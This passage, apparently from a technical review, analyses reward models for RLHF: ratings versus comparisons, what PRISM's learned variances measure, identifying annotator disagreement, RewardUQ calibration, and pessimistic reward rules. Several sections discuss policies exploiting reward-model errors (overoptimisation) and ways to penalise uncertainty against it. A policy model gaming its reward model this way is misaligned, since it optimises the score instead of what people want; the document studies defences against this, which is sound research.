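Ratings fix the scale of a reward model's scores, which comparisons leave undetermined. A model that predicts ratings between 0 and 4 can't freely rescale its means and variances, because its predictions would no longer match the ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) point out that a predicted 4 means "perfectly helpful", whereas their best model trained on comparisons gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 with no fixed meaning.

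A drawback of a bounded scale is that it limits the standard deviation near its ends. On a scale from 0 to 4, a response with an average rating of 3.9 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.62, while an average of 2 allows up to 2. Ratings of the best responses therefore always look fairly certain, and policy training pushes the model toward these responses.

Ratings also miss small differences. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated two responses and then chose between them. When the helpfulness ratings were equal, they still consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of cases. Neither format has a clear advantage in accuracy. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter models on both kinds of label for the same prompts and responses, and the best versions scored 93.0 on RewardBench with ratings and 92.7 with comparisons. Training the rating model further on comparisons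 gave 93.7. The best rating model used helpfulness alone, and training on all five attributes lowered the score to 92.4.

The main cost is collecting good ratings. Even HelpSteer2, with its large pool of raters, has only about 20,000 rated responses. Language models can produce ratings more cheaply, but Zhang and colleagues warn that reward models may inherit the language models' biases. As evidence, they report that a 2-billion-parameter model scored higher when trained on HelpSteer2 than on 240,000 responses with GPT ratings, by 55.8 to 50.6. But in their results for the larger Mistral model, training on the GPT ratings gave the higher score, by 76.3 to 66.0.

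Named attributes also limit what the experts can represent. Of ArmoRM's 19 attributes, five concern code, several measure overall quality and none measures humour. For the dark joke, ArmoRM has a head for safety but can score the humour only indirectly, through heads such as helpfulness or overall quality. Its gate can't correct this because it can only reweight existing heads. Adding a humour head would require people to rate jokes for humour, whereas PRISM can learn a humour expert from comparisons in which people preferred the funnier response, even if nobody recorded why.

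## What the learned variance measures

Zhou and colleagues interpret the means of PRISM's experts as representing legitimate disagreement, such as between humour and safety, and the variances as representing epistemic uncertainty, which they take to include ambiguity. Whether training produces this division depends on what the loss rewards and how much information the labels contain.

### Label conflict and missing knowledge

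The learned variance affects the loss only through the predicted choice probabilities, so training stops adjusting it once those probabilities match the split in the labels. Suppose ten annotators split 6–4 over one pair of jokes and 10,000 split 6,000–4,000 over another. The best prediction is 0.6 for both pairs, so the best ratio of reward gap to spread is also the same. But ten votes give the population's true split only to within about 15 percentage points, while 10,000 give it to within about half a point. That margin is epistemic uncertainty, because more votes shrink it, and the learned variance does not measure it.

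*RewardUQ* classifies such variances as aleatoric because they add randomness to the choice itself, no matter how much the model has learned. A survey, *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), also treats the variance of a reward distribution as aleatoric. It uses "epistemic" only for Bayesian reward models, which have a probability distribution over their weights.

A variance head may still give a high value on unfamiliar input, but the loss does not train it to. PRISM computes the deviation for a Welsh joke with the same weights v that it fitted to English comparisons. The deviation stays the same if the unfamiliar text moves the hidden vector h in a direction orthogonal to v, and falls if the text moves h against v. It rises only if h happens to resemble the vectors on which labels conflicted.

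A Bayesian linear head, one of the methods that *RewardUQ* compares, behaves almost in reverse. It scores a response as a weighted sum of the features in h and computes the uncertainty as

u = √(hᵀH⁻¹h), where H = λI + Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)(h⁺ − h⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over the training comparisons, h⁺ and h⁻ are the vectors of the chosen and rejected responses, and λ sets how uncertain the weights were before training. Suppose h has two features, λ is 1, and the responses in each of 100 comparisons differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. A response with features (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of 0.10, and one with features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1. Flipping half the labels would leave both numbers unchanged, because swapping h⁺ and h⁻ doesn't alter H. The uncertainty therefore depends on which differences the training data cover and doesn't depend on whether the labels conflict.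 The full Bayesian formula also weights each comparison by how close its predicted probability is to one half, but *RewardUQ* omits these weights to save computation.

Hesitant annotators give inconsistent labels, but so do two groups of confident annotators with opposite tastes. A variance head can learn where labels are inconsistent, but PRISM would need some way to tell these two cases apart, even if Zhou and colleagues use "epistemic" to mean the annotators' ignorance rather than the model's.

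### Three populations behind one even split

PRISM can fit an even split in preference labels equally well in more than one way. Two equally weighted experts with small variances and reward gaps of 3 and −3 represent a disagreement, and their probabilities average 0.5. Two experts with reward gaps of zero represent no preference and also give 0.5, whatever their variances.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that this ambiguity comes from the labels and not from any particular model. They assume that each person has a stable type, which can include values, tastes or a way of reading the instructions. Asked to compare A with B, a person may prefer A (scored +1), prefer B (−1) or have no strict preference (0). Three quantities describe the population's answers to one comparison:

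- μ, the average answer
- τ, the variance between people in their own average answers, which the paper calls persistent disagreement
- α, the share of answers that express no strict preference

If the interface forces a choice, people with no preference toss a fair coin. The probability of choosing A is then (1 + μ)/2, so even unlimited anonymous labels reveal only μ. The theorem gives the exact range of populations that remain possible:

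α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For an even split, μ is zero, but different populations can produce it. Everyone may be equally noisy, choosing A on some occasions and B on others (τ = 0, α = 0). The population may consist of two fixed camps that never change their minds (τ = 1, α = 0). Or nobody may have a preference (τ = 0, α = 1). For a 60–40 split, α can be anything up to 0.8, and τ can be anything up to 0.96 if α is zero.

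A developer might respond to these populations differently, averaging out noise, personalising answers for two camps, and asking a follow-up question when people have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that if two populations produce the same anonymous choices, any test for telling them apart must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Recruiting more annotators doesn't help, since each adds only another anonymous vote.

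### Repeat answers and the option to abstain

Asking the same person twice reveals τ. If Y₁ and Y₂ are one person's two answers, each scored +1 or −1, then

τ = E[Y₁Y₂] − (E[Y])²

This is the covariance of the two answers. A person whose average answer is m gives two independent answers whose product averages m². Averaging over people and subtracting μ² leaves the variance of m, which is τ.

Suppose 60 per cent of all choices favour the risky joke. The table shows three populations that would produce this result.

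| Population | Same person disagrees with self | Two people disagree | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the risky joke 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0 |
| Half pick it 90% of the time, half 30% | 30% | 48% | 0.36 |
| 60% always pick it, 40% never do | 0% | 48% | 0.96 |

In the middle row, a person's two answers match 70 per cent of the time, so E[Y₁Y₂] is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The average answer is 0.2, and subtracting its square gives τ = 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.36. The difference between the two disagreement rates is always τ/2, which is 18 percentage points here.

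Asking the same person to repeat a comparison can't separate noisy preferences from no preference, because someone who chooses at random each time looks the same as someone who wavers. An option to abstain reveals α directly but can't separate noise from consistent disagreement between groups. Together, the two methods identify all three quantities.

Collecting enough answers could be expensive. In their simulations, Saravanan and colleagues place the boundaries between noise, camps and no preference at 0.15, and the closest true value is 0.13 away. For a single comparison, their formula guarantees the right classification with 95 per cent confidence given about 9,100 repeat pairs, 36,000 ordinary labels and 570 answers with an option to abstain. This guarantee is conservative, since the combined method reliably recovered the right action in the simulations with 512 ordinary labels and at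 most 64 answers of each other kind per comparison. Even so, preference datasets often have only a few labels per pair, so developers would have to pool similar comparisons or collect repeats on a small sample.

The formula also assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first once their type is known. People who remember their first answer may repeat it for consistency, which would make noise look like lasting disagreement. A high τ doesn't show that the disagreement is legitimate, because a stable misreading of the instructions raises τ as much as a difference in values does.

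### Context, rankings and shared structure

PRISM's data include more than votes on isolated pairs, and the additional information, such as the criteria in RPR, may help to resolve the ambiguity. If annotators split evenly over two answers but nearly all agree once they know the criterion, the split came from missing context rather than noise. This test works only when someone has recorded the context. Even then, the context can't correct the variances in PRISM, because Zhou and colleagues freeze the experts before they train the router on labels with context. The router can give less weight to an expert whose variance reflects such conflict, but it can't remove the conflict from the variance.

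Rankings of three or more responses also help, because they link several choices to one person. Suppose half the population ranks three jokes A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair would split evenly, as it would if everyone ranked at random, but only two of the six possible orders would appear. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that such rankings can identify hidden groups in a setting where binary comparisons cannot. However, one ranking per person doesn't show whether that person would give the same order a week later, so it can't replace asking the same person again to measure persistent disagreement.

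Without rankings, a model can still use structure shared between comparisons. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies a population of two groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores. It proves that with at least five items, the exact choice probabilities for all pairs almost always determine both groups' scores and sizes, up to swapping the groups' names. Four items are enough if people choose the best of three or rank the whole list.

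Four items are too few for pairwise choices because they give more unknowns than equations. With n items, each of the two groups has n − 1 free scores, since only differences matter, and the groups' relative size adds one more unknown. Each pair of items gives one equation. Four items therefore give seven unknowns but only six equations, while five items give nine unknowns and ten equations. Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so the result needed a proof, which Zhang and colleagues supply using algebraic geometry.

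This is compatible with the theorem of Saravanan and colleagues, who assume nothing about how choices on different pairs are related. But the theorem offers little assurance about PRISM. It covers only two groups, while PRISM has eight experts, and it assumes unlimited data. It doesn't establish how many comparisons a developer needs or whether gradient training would find the solution. PRISM's experts also have a free variance for each response, whereas the noise in the theorem has a fixed form. HelpSteer2 and RPR have only two responses per prompt, which gives one equation for three unknowns.

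An exception to "almost always" occurs when two groups of equal size have exactly opposite scores, because every pair then splits evenly, however strong the groups' preferences are. RPR, with its paired reversals, comes close to this case. If PRISM's experts separate on pairs that carry both labels equally often, something other than those labels must be the cause, such as the experts' starting weights or other training data.

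Experts that apply the same weights to every prompt can combine information across prompts, but *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that training supports meaningful comparisons only between items or features that similar comparisons connect. Training on jokes can therefore improve an expert's variance estimates for limericks if the frozen network represents the two similarly, but it may not help with legal advice.

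### Predicting real disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) tests whether learned variances can identify pairs on which annotators disagree. It uses MultiPref, in which several people compared each pair, and a version of HelpSteer2 with the discarded annotations restored. In that version, annotators disagree on 24 per cent of pairs. The detection score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which people agree, so random guessing scores 0.5. Models with variances rank a pair as more divisive when the means are closer together and the standard deviations are larger.

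| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley-Terry score | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, from choices | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, from strengths | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over ratings | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The version trained on choices is the closest to a single PRISM expert. It treats the two rewards as independent and maximises the likelihood of the chosen response, though it uses Φ instead of the logistic function. Its detection scores are barely above chance, with a standard error of about 0.04 given roughly 55 divisive pairs in the MultiPref test set and 75 in the HelpSteer2 test set. Variances learned from choices alone may therefore be weak even as measures of label conflict.

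The version trained on preference strengths uses labels for ties, slight preferences and strong preferences, and assigns a fixed reward difference to each. The best-fitting mean difference is zero both when everyone reports a tie and when half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, but the spread is small in the first case and large in the second. The labels therefore help the model distinguish indifference from conflict, much as an option to abstain would. They improved both accuracy and the detection of divisive pairs, although a detector with the best score in the table, 0.648, would still miss many of those pairs.

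Some causes of disagreement are also hard to classify as either preference or ignorance. In samples from both datasets, the researchers found underspecified prompts, differing tastes in length and format, disputes over when a model should refuse, and errors that some annotators missed or judged less serious. Only the missed errors clearly reflect a lack of knowledge. PRISM's definition counts the ambiguity of an underspecified prompt as epistemic, but each annotator may have a clear preference under a valid reading of the prompt.

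A fitted spread can also change for reasons unrelated to people's judgements. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a scale to comparisons but does not interpret it as annotation noise. The paper shows that variation in response length can shift the scale even when normalised reward differences and preference strength stay the same.

### Flipped labels and unfamiliar data

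Sun and colleagues argue that PURM, which gives each response a single normal distribution, captures both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They don't use the standard deviation itself, because a large one matters less when the means are far apart. Instead, they measure how much the reward distributions of two responses overlap:

overlap = √(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

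A response's uncertainty is its average overlap with many other responses, and a dataset's uncertainty is the average overlap between the responses in it.

To test aleatoric uncertainty, Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels. PURM's uncertainty rose until about half the labels were reversed, then fell as the model became confident in the opposite preference. Aleatoric uncertainty should follow this pattern, because labels that are 70 per cent reversed are as consistent as labels that are 30 per cent reversed. An ensemble of five ordinary reward models didn't follow it, but that isn't necessarily a fault, because an ensemble's disagreement is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty.

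However, the test doesn't isolate the learned variance. Reversing half the labels also removes any reason for the means to differ. If every standard deviation stays at 0.5 while the typical gap between means shrinks from 2 to 0.2, the overlap rises from 0.14 to 0.98. An ordinary reward model with a fixed spread added to every score could therefore show the same pattern. Random reversals simulate only noise, so the test can't show whether PURM would distinguish noise from two camps of annotators with opposing preferences.

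To test epistemic uncertainty, the PURM paper compared RewardBench's chat questions with two mathematics datasets, a legal dataset, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. PURM's uncertainty was higher on all five than on the chat questions, while the ensemble's was about the same on all six. The overlap measure is a problem here too, because if the mathematics answers are closer in quality than the chat answers, their mean rewards will be closer and their overlap higher, even if the model scores them accurately. A better test would compare PURM's uncertainty on the pairs it ranks correctly and incorrectly within each dataset.

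Zhou and colleagues report that PRISM's average uncertainty is 25.28 per cent higher on RewardBench, which they treat as out-of-distribution, than on HelpSteer2, one of its training sources. They conclude that PRISM signals a lack of confidence on unfamiliar prompts. But PRISM is about 13 points more accurate on RewardBench, so its uncertainty is higher where it makes fewer mistakes. HelpSteer2 is harder partly because its labels conflict, but if the variance tracked that conflict, it should be higher on HelpSteer2.

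The difference also has little effect on the predicted probability. If an expert's standard deviations rise from 0.32 to 0.40 on a pair with a reward gap of 1, the probability stays at 0.72 to two decimal places. A large variance penalty in the effective reward could still make such a difference useful, but only if the difference reflected the reliability of individual scores.

Neither test includes responses from a policy in training. RewardBench and the legal and foreign-language data differ from the training data in topic, language or source, but nobody selected their responses for scoring highly on PRISM or PURM. Policy training favours responses that the mean head scores too highly, often on familiar prompts. PRISM's variance head uses the same hidden vector as the mean head and has no labels for those responses, so its estimates for them may be just as wrong.

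PURM's overlap measure could even make extreme scores look safe. If every standard deviation is 0.5, a response whose mean is 3 points above the others has an overlap with them of about 0.01, whether or not that score is accurate. Researchers could test the uncertainty estimates directly by collecting responses at several points in policy training, having people or a gold reward model score them, and checking whether uncertainty rises with the reward model's error.

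### Calibration and RewardUQ

A model is well calibrated if choices it gives a 70 per cent probability occur about 70 per cent of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions with similar probabilities and averages the difference between predicted and observed frequencies. If a model predicts 70 per cent for a group of comparisons and the observed frequency is 65 per cent, that group's error is 5 percentage points. Calibration can't show why a prediction is uncertain, because a prediction of 60 per cent for a 60–40 split is equally well calibrated for all three populations in the earlier table.

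*RewardUQ* extends the idea to epistemic uncertainty by giving each reward an interval, r ± βu, where u is the model's uncertainty and β is a scaling factor. Suppose joke A scores 1.2 ± 0.3 and joke B scores 0.4 ± 0.3. The true gap could then range from 0.2 to 1.4, so the probability that people prefer A is between 0.55 and 0.80. The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) measures how far observed frequencies fall outside such bounds.

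Very wide intervals would make the EBCE zero while being useless, so *RewardUQ* adds a ranking score. It counts a prediction as confident when the two responses' intervals don't overlap:

score = CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident predictions in each group. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right and is confident about 400 of those and 40 of its mistakes. Its ranking score is 400/840 − 40/360, or 0.37. If it were confident about all 1,000, its score would rise to 800/840 − 200/360, or 0.40. The ranking score therefore doesn't always penalise overconfidence when accuracy is high.

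The study compares four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small scoring heads on a frozen language model
- an ensemble of eight sets of low-rank adapters, which adjust all the model's layers cheaply
- a model trained directly on preferences, with parts of its final representation randomly switched off 20 times to produce a spread of scores
- the Bayesian linear head described above

The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons, and tested it on RewardBench. They repeated the training on two other datasets. They started from either general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork models with up to 8 billion parameters, which had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons.

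No method was best in every setting, and the base model mattered more than the method. The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings but trailed the ensemble of small heads after training on UltraFeedback. Both methods rely on a frozen network and did much better with a Skywork base. With a general base, they fell behind the methods that adjust the whole network. Gains shrank as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration was usually reasonable, with an ECE below 0.10 and an EBCE below 0.04, although the EBCE of the small-head ensemble rose sharply with the 32-billion-parameter base.

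These results support PRISM's choice of a frozen network that was already a reward model. They don't validate its variances, because the comparison leaves out heads that predict both a mean and a variance. The Bayesian method would be easy to add to PRISM, since PRISM's mean heads are also linear functions of a frozen vector. Each expert would then have separate numbers for label conflict and gaps in its training data, though the second would still depend on how well the frozen vectors represent responses.

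*RewardUQ* also includes a remedy for the arbitrary zero points that distort PRISM's comparisons between experts. In an ensemble, these offsets would inflate the standard deviation even if every member ranked responses identically. *RewardUQ* therefore penalizes the squared sum of each pair's two rewards, which pulls every head's scores towards zero. PRISM's first stage could use the same penalty without generating extra responses.

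*RewardUQ* doesn't train any policies, in order to assess the quality of the estimates separately from the complications of reinforcement learning. Good calibration on RewardBench may therefore not last once a policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses calibrated intervals during policy training and sets their width from errors on held-out data, a method called conformal prediction.

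## Turning a distribution of rewards into one number

PPO and GRPO need one number per response, so developers must decide how much a spread in the reward distribution should cost. In a mixture, the spread has two sources, and the total variance splits exactly between them:

total variance = Σₖ wₖσₖ² + Σₖ wₖ(μₖ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the weighted mean of the experts' scores. The first sum is the within-expert variance, the average spread that the experts report around their own scores. The second is the between-expert variance, which grows as their scores move apart.

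For the request for dark humour, the humour expert has a weight of 0.8 and the safety expert 0.2. With standard deviations of 0.3 and 2, the two jokes compare as follows:

| | Risky joke | Safe joke |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 1.40 | 0.36 |
| Within-expert variance | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Between-expert variance | 1.44 | 0.10 |
| Total variance | 2.31 | 0.97 |

A penalty of 0.78 times the total variance is enough to cancel the risky joke's lead. All of that effect comes from the between-expert variance, because both jokes have the same within-expert variance. Penalizing only the within-expert variance would leave the lead at 1.04.

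With two experts, the between-expert variance is w(1 − w)(μ₁ − μ₂)², which is largest when the weights are equal. A router that can't infer what the user wants therefore raises this variance, even if the user has a clear preference.

The experts' arbitrary zero points also distort the between-expert variance. Suppose two equally weighted experts both score response A at 0, but the first scores response B at 1 and the second scores it at 0. The variance is 0 for A and 0.25 for B. Subtracting 2 from all the first expert's scores changes none of its predictions about annotators' choices, but it raises A's variance to 1 and leaves B's at 0.25, so A now looks more disputed than B. Developers need to align the experts' scores before using this variance, for example with the penalty on summed rewards from *RewardUQ*.

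### A worst case at a price

Hahami and colleagues derive a pessimistic reward by imagining an adversary who wants the response to look bad. The reward model believes in a distribution p. The adversary may replace it with any other distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

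To solve this, let Z be the average of e^(−r/β) under p, and let Q*(r) = p(r)e^(−r/β)/Z, which is p tilted towards low rewards. Substituting Q* into the definition of the KL divergence gives, for every Q,

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log Z

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The adversary's best choice is therefore Q*, and the effective reward is

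r̃ = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

When β is 1 and a response's reward is equally likely to be 2 or −2, the adversary puts 98 per cent of the probability on −2. This lowers the expected reward from 0 to −1.93. Adding the penalty of 0.60 for changing the probabilities gives an effective reward of −1.33.

The same paper derives an optimistic reward. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies a response's reference probability by e^(r/β). If r is uncertain, a Bayesian average of this factor over the possible values of r gives an effective reward of +β log E_p[e^(r/β)]. This is never below the mean reward, and for the response above it is +1.33. Uncertainty alone is therefore no reason to lower a reward. The reason for pessimism is that policy training searches for high scores and so tends to find responses that the reward model overrates.

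### Three rules for ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, proposed three ways to combine the scores of several reward models:

- the mean score
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation

Taking the mean of the members' rewards gives little protection against overrating, because one member that badly overrates a response can pull the average up. Taking the minimum prevents the error if at least one member doesn't overrate the response, but it can be too cautious. The variance rule lowers the reward when the members disagree, by an amount the developer tunes.

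Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are limits or approximations of their formula. As β grows, the adversary's price becomes prohibitive, Q stays close to p, and r̃ approaches the mean. As β shrinks towards zero, the adversary can move all the probability to the worst member, and r̃ approaches the minimum. For values in between, the formula expands into a series:

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

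where κ₃ is the average cubed distance from the mean, which is positive when the distribution has a long upper tail. For a normal distribution, κ₃ and all later terms are zero. The variance rule is then exact, with λ equal to 1/(2β).

The scores from a real ensemble can be far from normally distributed. The table compares the rules on three responses, each scored by five ensemble members, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5.

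| Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.22 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −0.42 |

In the second row, one member has probably scored the response too high. The mean ranks this response above the first, while the other rules rank it below. But the variance rule scores it at 0, lower than any member did. Hahami and colleagues show the same problem in an ensemble of ten, where eight members score a response high and two score it low. At small β, the variance rule scores that response below the lowest member's score, which no reweighting of the members could do. The variance rule also treats the second and third rows alike, although a single low score calls for a different response than a single high one. The exact formula separates the two rows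 by 1.6 points.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles. With five members, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of about 71 per cent, and the later terms are even harder to estimate. The direct formula tends to come out too high on a small sample, and a single low score can dominate it when β is small.

Hahami and colleagues also propose using the same β for the adversary as for the policy's KL penalty, so that λ needs no tuning. This can make the penalty for uncertainty very strong. In the best-of-n experiments of Coste and colleagues, a λ of 0.5 worked best. Their PPO runs combined the pessimistic rules with a KL coefficient of 0.01, and using that value for the shared β would make λ equal to 50. The best λ for PPO need not match the best one for best-of-n, but a hundredfold difference is hard to dismiss. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge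 that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal. A fixed λ also makes calibration more important, because a model whose standard deviations are twice as large as they should be incurs four times the intended penalty.

### The formula for a mixture of Gaussians

Hahami and colleagues mention mixtures of Gaussians only as a direction for later work, but their formula extends to them in one step. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). A mixture's average is the weighted sum over its experts, so

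r̃ = −β log Σₖ wₖ exp(−μₖ/β + σₖ²/(2β²))

The problem of small samples does not arise here, because the model outputs every weight, mean and variance. The formula is easier to read in two steps. First, each expert gets its own pessimistic score, aₖ = μₖ − σₖ²/(2β). Then the scores combine as

r̃ = −β log Σₖ wₖe^(−aₖ/β)

which is a soft minimum. It lies between the lowest aₖ and the weighted average of them all.

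Suppose two equally weighted experts give the risky joke mean scores of 2 and −2, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, and β is 1. Their pessimistic scores are 1.875 and −2.125. The weighted sum is ½(e^(−1.875) + e^(2.125)), or 4.26, so the effective reward is −ln(4.26), or −1.45.

The variance rule gives a lower result. The mean is 0 and the total variance is 0.25 + 4, so the mean minus half the variance is −2.125. A single Gaussian with the same mean and total variance also gives −2.125, since the variance rule is exact for a Gaussian. Replacing the mixture with one wide bell curve lowers the joke's score by a further 0.67 points, because the bell curve puts more probability well below −2, where the mixture has its lower peak.

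The error grows quickly as the experts' means move apart. With means of 4 and −4, the variance rule gives −8.125 and the exact formula gives −3.43. With means of 1 and −1, the two nearly agree, at −0.63 and −0.56. The variance rule subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the experts. The exact reward is at most β log(1/wₖ) above each expert k's pessimistic score, so at large distances it falls at about the same rate as the lowest score.

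In PRISM, the soft minimum gives an expert more influence when its variance is large, although Zhou and colleagues want uncertain experts to have less. In the request for dark humour, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and both experts' deviations at 0.3, the risky joke scores 0.38 and the safe joke 0.27. If the safety expert's deviations rise to 2 for both jokes, the safe joke scores higher, at −0.21 against −1.42. The adversary then puts 97 per cent of its probability for the risky joke on the safety expert, which has a fifth of the router's weight and is the less certain of the two. If β rises to 2, the risky joke again scores higher, at 0.35 against 0.14.

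Very small values of β make this worse. A normal distribution has no lowest value, so as β approaches zero, the effective reward falls without limit and comes to depend only on the expert with the largest variance. PRISM's reported uncertainty differs by about a quarter between its familiar and unfamiliar test sets. For a single expert, a difference of that size, such as a rise in the standard deviation from 0.32 to 0.40, lowers the effective reward by 0.03 points when β is 1 and by 2.9 points when β is 0.01. A policy trained with the smaller value would mostly learn to produce responses for which the variance head predicts low variance.

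### Whether disagreement should cost anything

The pessimistic formula treats spread within an expert and spread between experts the same way. That makes sense for the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, who train every member on the same data with the same settings and vary only the random seed, which changes the starting weights of the scoring head and the order of the examples. The members don't represent people with different values, so their disagreement is a sign that the data were not enough to determine the reward. The members may also share errors that don't show up as disagreement.

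*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches several linear heads to one shared network and takes the lowest score, on the grounds that the minimum suits epistemic uncertainty better than the mean or a lower confidence bound. PRISM has a similar architecture, but its experts are supposed to differ because people do, so taking their lowest score would penalise a response for appealing to some people and not others. Whether the minimum is a sensible rule therefore depends on what the heads represent, which the architecture doesn't determine.

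Getting this wrong makes the policy prefer bland responses. With β at 1, the joke that half the users love and half dislike has an effective reward of −1.45. A dull joke that both experts score at −1, with deviations of 0.5, has a higher effective reward of −1.125, so the policy would learn to tell the dull joke even though nobody likes it.

Dorka penalises responses that some users would find excellent and others poor, because even occasional bad answers can leave a chat model's users dissatisfied. This is reasonable for a product with a broad audience and no information about who is asking. The argument is much weaker when the prompt makes the user's wishes clear, as a request for dark humour does.

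One alternative is to average the experts' pessimistic scores:

Σₖ wₖaₖ = μ̄ − (within-expert variance)/(2β)

This penalises only the spread that each expert reports about its own score. The contested joke then scores −0.125, the same as a joke that both experts rate at 0. In the request for dark humour, the risky joke keeps its full lead of 1.04 as long as the safety expert is equally uncertain about both jokes. Developers could also use one value of β within experts and a larger one between them, to penalise disagreement only a little. Either choice assumes that variance within experts measures ignorance and variance between them measures differences in values. PRISM's training doesn't guarantee this, so the split is only a starting point, though a better one than a single penalty on total variance.

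Using the mean reward without penalising disagreement also biases the policy. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that ordinary RLHF greatly overrepresents the majority when preferences conflict. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, the fitted reward for A is 0.41 higher. With a reference model that produces both responses equally often, the best policy chooses A 60 per cent of the time when β is 1, but 98 per cent of the time when β is 0.1. Penalising disagreement instead makes the policy replace both contested responses with a bland one.

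*Position* (2026), a paper on pluralism in AI alignment, supports representing diverse views only for legitimate trade-offs between values, above an objective floor. Under such a rule, a joke would not be penalised for its dark humour, but one that fell below the floor would be rejected however many people enjoyed it. In a mixture, some experts would therefore act as constraints instead of receiving a weight in the combined score. PRISM's experts acquire their roles only after training, so someone would first have to establish which of them measures whether a response meets the floor.

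### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues also use a minimum, but they take it over groups of people rather than over scores for one response. Their policy objective is

maximise over π: min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The expectation averages over all prompts and all the policy's responses, so a response may displease one group as long as other responses make up for it.

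Suppose joke A scores 2 with one group and −2 with the other, joke B does the reverse, and joke C scores −0.5 with both. Taking the minimum for each response scores A and B at −2 and C at −0.5, so the policy tells only C. Under Chakraborty and colleagues' rule, ignoring the KL term, a policy that tells A and B half the time each gives both groups an average of 0, which beats −0.5. The group rule can therefore preserve variety that the response-level minimum would remove.

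The idea comes from egalitarian theories of social choice and shares their best-known difficulty, which is that the worst-off group has the same power whether it makes up 1 per cent of the population or 50 per cent. The soft minimum for a single response reduces this problem because it includes the weights, although a group of 1 per cent can still hold a response's reward to within 4.6β of its own pessimistic score. The group rule also requires scores that are comparable between groups, since a group whose reward model has a low zero point will look badly off whatever the policy does. *MPO* (2025) also objects that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and that training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning against them is expensive.

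### Exponential utility and quantiles

Dorka turns QRM's output into an effective reward with an exponential utility:

U = E[−e^(−λr)]

Low rewards reduce U steeply, so U penalises a distribution with a peak at low rewards even when a peak at high rewards balances the mean. U ranks any set of responses in the same order as the pessimistic reward r̃ with β = 1/λ, because −(1/λ) log(−U) equals r̃.

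They can still train different policies, because reinforcement learning averages rewards and responds to the size of the differences. With λ at 1 and no uncertainty, raising a response from −2 to 0 increases U by 6.4, while raising it from 0 to 2 increases U by only 0.9. Taking the logarithm would make both increases equal to 2. Dorka trains on pairs of responses, comparing each with the other, so prompts on which both score badly cause much larger updates. This fits his aim of avoiding terrible answers, but it adds a second form of caution to the penalty for spread.

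QRM computes U by applying the exponential to each of its 19 quantiles and averaging the results. The quantiles stop at the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the average leaves out the lowest part of the distribution, where pessimism has the most effect. For a normal distribution, the 19 values have 75 per cent of the true variance. QRM loses more by averaging the attributes' quantiles, which removes the spread between attributes. If the experts in the contested joke were QRM attributes, the exact utility of the averaged distribution would correspond to a reward of −0.125, compared with −1.45 for a true mixture.

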